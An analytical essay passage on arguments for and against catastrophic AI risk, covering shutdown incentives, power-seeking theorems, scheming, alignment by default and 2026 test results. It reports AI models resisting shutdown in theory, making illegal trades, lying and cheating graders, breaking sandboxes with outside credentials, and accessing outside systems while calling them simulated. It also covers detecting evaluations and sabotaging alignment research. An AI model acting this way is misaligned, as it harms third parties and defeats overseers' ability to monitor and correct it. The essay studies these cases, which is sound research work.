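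Adding an effective penalty is harder than it sounds. A penalty of 0.05 stops working when the chance of being switched off rises above 5 per cent. It also fails if the task is worth 10 instead of 1, because a 2 per cent chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 0.2, which is larger than the penalty. A huge penalty would solve both problems, but only for the actions it covers. Zador argued that killing people would rarely be the best plan, and suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch, which a penalty for harming people would not rule out. Russell answered that this was another of the things he wanted to prevent.

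Correcting the objective later has a similar weakness. If a new objective would leave the coffee undelivered, the robot has as much reason to resist the change as to resist being switched off. LeCun's remedy works as long as people can still impose it, and Russell doubts they could impose it on a much more capable machine.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure would be at least five times the usual estimate for a civilisation-threatening asteroid impact in a century. LeCun denied that the risk was high, but he relied on people taking precautions. He agreed that objectives must be open to revision and that people must revise them when bad effects appear.

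### Do most goals lead to power?

Russell had shown that a robot can have a reason to resist shutdown, but not how common such reasons are. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, meaning that doing so collects the most reward possible. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down have these symmetries.

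"Most" here means that, for any reward function, the option-preserving choice is optimal in at least half of the ways to rearrange which states get which rewards. For example, if an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different value, there are 24 ways to assign the values. Being switched off gets the highest value in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better to stay on. Staying on is better more often only because it leads to three states rather than one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the guarantee from a half to three-quarters for a small environment in the original paper.

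The theorem is a reply to the charge that only people who project human psychology onto machines would expect them to seek power. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner attributes the tendency to the structure of the environment. But the theorem counts all rearrangements of the rewards equally, and developers don't choose goals at random. If LeCun is right that developers will choose sensible goals, those goals could all belong to the minority that doesn't favour power.

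Turner later called the assumption about rearrangements unrealistic and came to think that studying optimal policies had been a mistake, because real systems don't follow them. He also warned against treating a reward function as a system's goal, because rewards change how a system behaves during training without necessarily making reward its goal. His paper with Tadepalli extended the theory to some decision-makers that are not optimal, including some that learn through training. For these, the results depend on how easily a change in settings can redirect the decision-maker towards a different target.

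Even a system that would benefit from power might not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. A theory that predicts catastrophe must show that AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, which is far more than keeping their options open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many situations no option clearly gives more power than another, so a tendency to seek power predicts little. The tendency is likely to predict more when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, which is also when a mistake would matter most.

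Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, questioned whether capable systems need to pursue goals single-mindedly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022), she uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards a goal without always doing whatever would best achieve it. A household robot could keep a house tidy by following a vast number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", without looking for strange new ways to do it. An AI that runs a supermarket chain could plan and forecast like a good manager without trying to take over the world to raise profits. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways, and Grace thinks buyers of AI may have similar preferences.

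She acknowledges that the economic argument has a limit. Buyers avoid side effects that hurt themselves but have less reason to avoid those that hurt others, so the market may produce more single-minded systems than is good for society. She also considers humans alarming enough, though they too are pseudo-agents.

Grace also challenges the fragility of value. She compares leaving out one value, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might do that, but AI systems trained on many photographs almost never do. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, its errors may be small and harmless. The comparison works for what a system knows about human values, but the system may not act on that knowledge. Grace grants that a system that only pretended to share its trainers' goals could have almost any goal. She presents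 her points as gaps in the case for danger and thinks others may be able to fill some of them.

### Yampolskiy's second survey

Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), published eight years after his survey with Sotala first appeared, sorts skeptics' objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. These groups split up the old "little risk, no action needed" category. The argument that a slow takeoff will leave time to prepare is now an objection about priorities. The arguments that superintelligence is impossible, or that machines won't seek power unless someone programs them to, are technical objections. The view that a superintelligence would be kind falls under ethics, and the view that ordinary research will solve the problem falls under miscellaneous.

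The new scheme better separates arguments that need different replies, but it mixes reasons for thinking the risk is small with reasons for not acting on it, such as the fear that safety work will slow a company down.

Yampolskiy also uses harsher language than the survey did. He calls dismissing the dangers of existing AI "denialism", but accepts "skepticism" as a fair name for doubts about future superintelligence, because nobody can yet test such a system. He suggests that some doubters comment without expertise, while others are experts in building AI but not in its safety. Some don't know the literature or have met only weak versions of the arguments. Researchers and companies have money and careers at stake, and he compares them to the tobacco industry. Optimism and a wish to protect one's self-esteem may also mislead people.

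Some of these explanations may well be true, and they matter when someone appeals to authority. If AI researchers have a financial interest in believing that their work is safe, their opinions in a poll deserve less weight. But a conflict of interest can't make an argument invalid. LeCun worked for a company that was building AI, but that doesn't affect the strength of his claim that designers will add safeguards. Bryson and Kime had explained the opposite view in a similar way, attributing fear of AI to over-identification with machines. Yampolskiy admits that he too has an interest, since he would benefit if his field grew.

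His appeals to expert opinion are also inconsistent. He defines denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", but he also describes most mainstream AI researchers as sceptical. When sceptics cite this majority, he answers that facts are not subject to a vote. That is correct, but it applies equally to the consensus he cites.

Yampolskiy replies briefly to the arguments themselves and acknowledges that he doesn't rebut them in depth. Some of his replies are effective. For example, he answers the claim that ordinary research will solve the problem automatically by pointing out that cybersecurity has never been completely solved despite great effort. His reply to LeCun is much weaker. He cites research suggesting that drives such as self-preservation emerge without anyone programming them in, but LeCun had already considered that and argued that safeguards would deal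 with it.

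## The position since 2023: arguments and evidence from trained language models

LeCun's safeguards were for machines whose objectives people write down, but nobody does that for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a network to predict enormous amounts of human text (pre-training), then adjust it using feedback on its answers (post-training). Any aims the model has come from this process, so the newer arguments for low risk are mostly about training.

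Some well-known optimists have kept to older arguments. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published by his firm a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls AI a computer program like any other, which people own and control. This is close to Bryson and Kime's view of AI as an artifact. In August 2025 LeCun proposed hardwiring AI systems so that they can only pursue objectives people give them, within guardrails such as submission to humans. This would build his answer to the coffee example into the system's architecture, but today's language models aren't designed that way.

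### Training as a means of control

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can offer only role models, rewards and punishments, yet most children turn out reasonably pro-social. Developers can read every number inside a network, control everything it sees, reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. They train the network by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each connection would affect performance and then adjusts all of them. Belrose and Pope argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and repurpose it to improve performance.

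*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that there is "a huge gap" between having a network's numbers and understanding them. That is true, but gradient descent works without anyone understanding the network, because it needs only a measure of performance. The real weakness of the argument for easy control is its reliance on that measure. Training removes plans that make performance worse, but a plan to behave well until a better opportunity comes may barely affect performance during training, so it may not be removed.

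The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a different objection in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He expects powerful AI to keep learning as it works, as a brain does, so experiments on it would go out of date as soon as it learned something new. Belrose replied that the argument for easy control applies to any system whose internals developers can optimise directly. Byrnes also thinks a takeover would be likely even if control had an easy technical solution, because some people wouldn't use it. The existence of such a solution would support a lower estimate of the risk, but the possibility that developers might not adopt it is a reason to act.

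### The dispute over counting

Belrose and Pope's second essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), is about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had argued that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an honest system needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

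Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A network that merely memorises its training examples can do almost anything on new ones, while a network that has learned the general rule must get them right. There are therefore far more memorisers, so training should nearly always produce one, but it rarely does. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 sums gets most of the others wrong, but the network still learned to add. Training could also reach bad networks. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and found them close to the good ones that ordinary training produces.

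The parody defeats any argument that relies on counting alone, including careless uses of Turner and colleagues' theorem. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that the goals future systems will actually have are what matter, and that human intentions and training will probably constrain those goals. In their view, anyone who thinks the goals will be essentially arbitrary should explain why.

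However, good test results are much weaker evidence against scheming than against memorisation, because a memoriser gives wrong answers on new examples, while a schemer gives the right answers on purpose. One commenter on the essay argued that a system with almost any goal could do well in training by scheming if it was capable enough.

Another example from the same discussion supports both sides. Researchers trained an AI on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in about 2 per cent of the training levels fixed this. So training can instil the wrong goal, and a small change can correct it, but someone first has to notice which two goals the training failed to distinguish.

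Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting one argument for scheming can't justify so low a figure. They also offer some direct evidence against it. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. This is reasonable, but they present it only briefly, and it doesn't support near-certainty about systems that nobody has built.

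### Two meanings of "by default"

Alignment by default is the view that ordinary training will produce AI that acts as people intend. "By default" can mean with no safety work at all, or with the safety work that companies already do. Safety work would be unnecessary only if the view were true in the first sense.

The AI researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso uses the second meaning in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). He finds current models "really nice and somewhat naive", and interprets their misbehaviour as an attempt to please. In one experiment, a model acting as a trader received an inside tip about a merger while its managers pressed it for results, and it made the illegal trade. The rate of illegal trading fell to nearly zero when the instructions strongly discouraged such conduct and rose to nearly 100 per cent when they encouraged it. In another, researchers trained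 a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 per cent.

Both results show that developers can change a model's behaviour, but also that they had to act to do so. Garriga-Alonso still wants "all the obvious things for alignment", and has written that if everyone stopped now, "we'd be in terrible shape". He therefore rejects the claim that no action is needed, though he thinks current efforts are about enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative work. He does accept that future models may bring risks that today's do not.

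Harry Law comes closer to the first meaning in the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026). He argues that human text is full of promises, excuses and accusations, and that a model can't learn to predict that text without learning the norms behind them. Post-training then selects from what the model has already learned. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis may be true in the abstract but is a poor guide to systems built this way, which should be partly aligned from the start.

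Law himself raises the best objection, which is that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain is not necessarily a saint. He replies that knowledge of human norms is what makes post-training work. That is plausible, but post-training must still get the model to act on those norms. Law also admits that users can easily steer a model that has had only pre-training towards unsafe answers. His argument is a good reason to expect safety work to succeed, but not a good reason to leave it out.

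Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, agrees that current models are "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, because people can still check what the models do. In early 2024 he put the chance that pre-training alone would cause a catastrophic problem at 5 to 10 per cent, and he has since lowered it to 1 to 5 per cent. He worries more about training AI to pursue results in the world over long periods, such as running a business, because this directly rewards gaining resources and influence. He had given such training a 20 to 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and he thinks it has hardly been tested.

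Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger disagree largely about whether people will still be able to see errors as models improve. Garriga-Alonso expects each generation of models to help check the next, which will be only slightly more capable. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope, but fears that a misaligned model could sabotage the research meant to align its successor.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, doubts that current models are well aligned. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he reports that they oversell their work, fail to mention problems and often cheat on very difficult tasks. Law sees this as the familiar human habit of cutting corners, which better supervision and incentives can reduce. Law may be right about the cause, but a model that hides poor work would be a bad choice to check its successor.

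Some estimates of the risk have fallen. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. This is a large concession to the optimists, but a 5 per cent chance of extinction is still a serious risk.

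### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument more on how societies adopt technology than on the character of AI systems. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to use them are separate steps, and the later ones are slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

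Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world. They argue that a company wouldn't let an AI make important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, and that audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs could keep people in control even if alignment was imperfect. This improves on Pinker's appeal to engineering common sense because they specify the controls and the stage at which to apply them.

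They want governments to act by making society more resilient, through measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

In a later essay with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI progress leading to catastrophe, they agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that a much stronger form of AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. Their reassurance therefore depends partly on the kind of AI that companies build and how fast they build it.

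### Incidents and test results

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

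Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and pursued their tasks recklessly. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

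An optimist can point out that none of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, hid its actions or coordinated with other systems. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on ordinary controls. But the isolation failed because of an ordinary mistake, and the company's tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The incidents are poor evidence that AI seeks power, but good evidence that it can cause unintended harm without doing so, as the internet worm of the 1980s did.

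*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), by a writer who is comparatively optimistic about alignment, treats such behaviour as evidence against the claim that AI is generally easy to steer. It suggests that faulty training tasks are the cause. In one carefully made set of mathematics problems, about a third of the official solutions contained an error. A model trained on such problems would earn no reward for correct reasoning, but might earn one for tricking the grader. If this explanation is right, developers can fix the problem, but only by inspecting and repairing their training tasks.

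Later models have done much better on a related test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain a program's actions. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. Anthropic found a fault and greatly reduced it, which is the kind of correction LeCun predicted.

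The low figure is harder to interpret if the model can detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If, for illustration, the same share applied to the sandbox test and the model committed no violations in those cases, all the violations would fall in the remaining 4 per cent of scenarios, where the violation rate would be 3.1 divided by 4, or about 78 per cent.

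Nothing suggests that the true figure is that high. The two numbers come from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on the thought. Tests could even overstate misbehaviour, since in Anthropic's replication the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The drop from 39 to 3.1 per cent is progress in tests, but it doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave when it believed the situation was real.

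Research on alignment training is similarly mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma, this training cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Optimists can take this as evidence that models learn general principles. But when the researchers trained models directly on cases like those in the test, scores improved while results on separate audits did not, so a good test score can be misleading.

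Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The two findings are compatible, since some kinds of training can generalize well even if most do not. An optimist can reply that developers only need to find the kinds that work. For now, developers identify them largely by testing models, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which may make the results less reliable.

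### Is there still ample time?

Brooks expected slow progress to leave people time to adapt. The independent evaluator METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. If that continued, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

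These are largely software tasks, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or factories will adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the figures and still expect slow change in the wider economy. But their argument is less reassuring about AI companies, which can use their own models for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Under Amdahl's law, research speed can at most double while people still do half the work, so this may be the harmless-looking phase that Sotala and Yampolskiy warned about. The comparison is loose, because better test results are not the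 same as faster research, and a shortage of computing power could hold progress back.

Staff at such a company would notice the acceleration, but the public might not. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. People may still have enough time to make AI safe, but it is no longer reasonable to count on decades of gradual progress.

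### From the AI Action Plan to the White House Accord

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, aimed to remove regulations that slowed AI down. In August David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong because there had been no rapid takeoff. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

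Even so, the government did not take the position that no action was needed. The Action Plan acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output. It called for research into understanding and controlling AI, and for tests of whether advanced models threatened national security. The plan opposed some measures because they were costly, much as McGinnis did, but supported others.

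On 29 September 2026, two months after Anthropic disclosed the first incidents, companies made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

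Officials now ask companies to take special measures against the risk of catastrophe, but this change doesn't show that they think a catastrophe is more likely than before. Voluntary audits cost the government little and slow companies less than strict regulation would, so an official could support them while still considering the risk small. Officials might also want to reassure the public or protect the industry's reputation.
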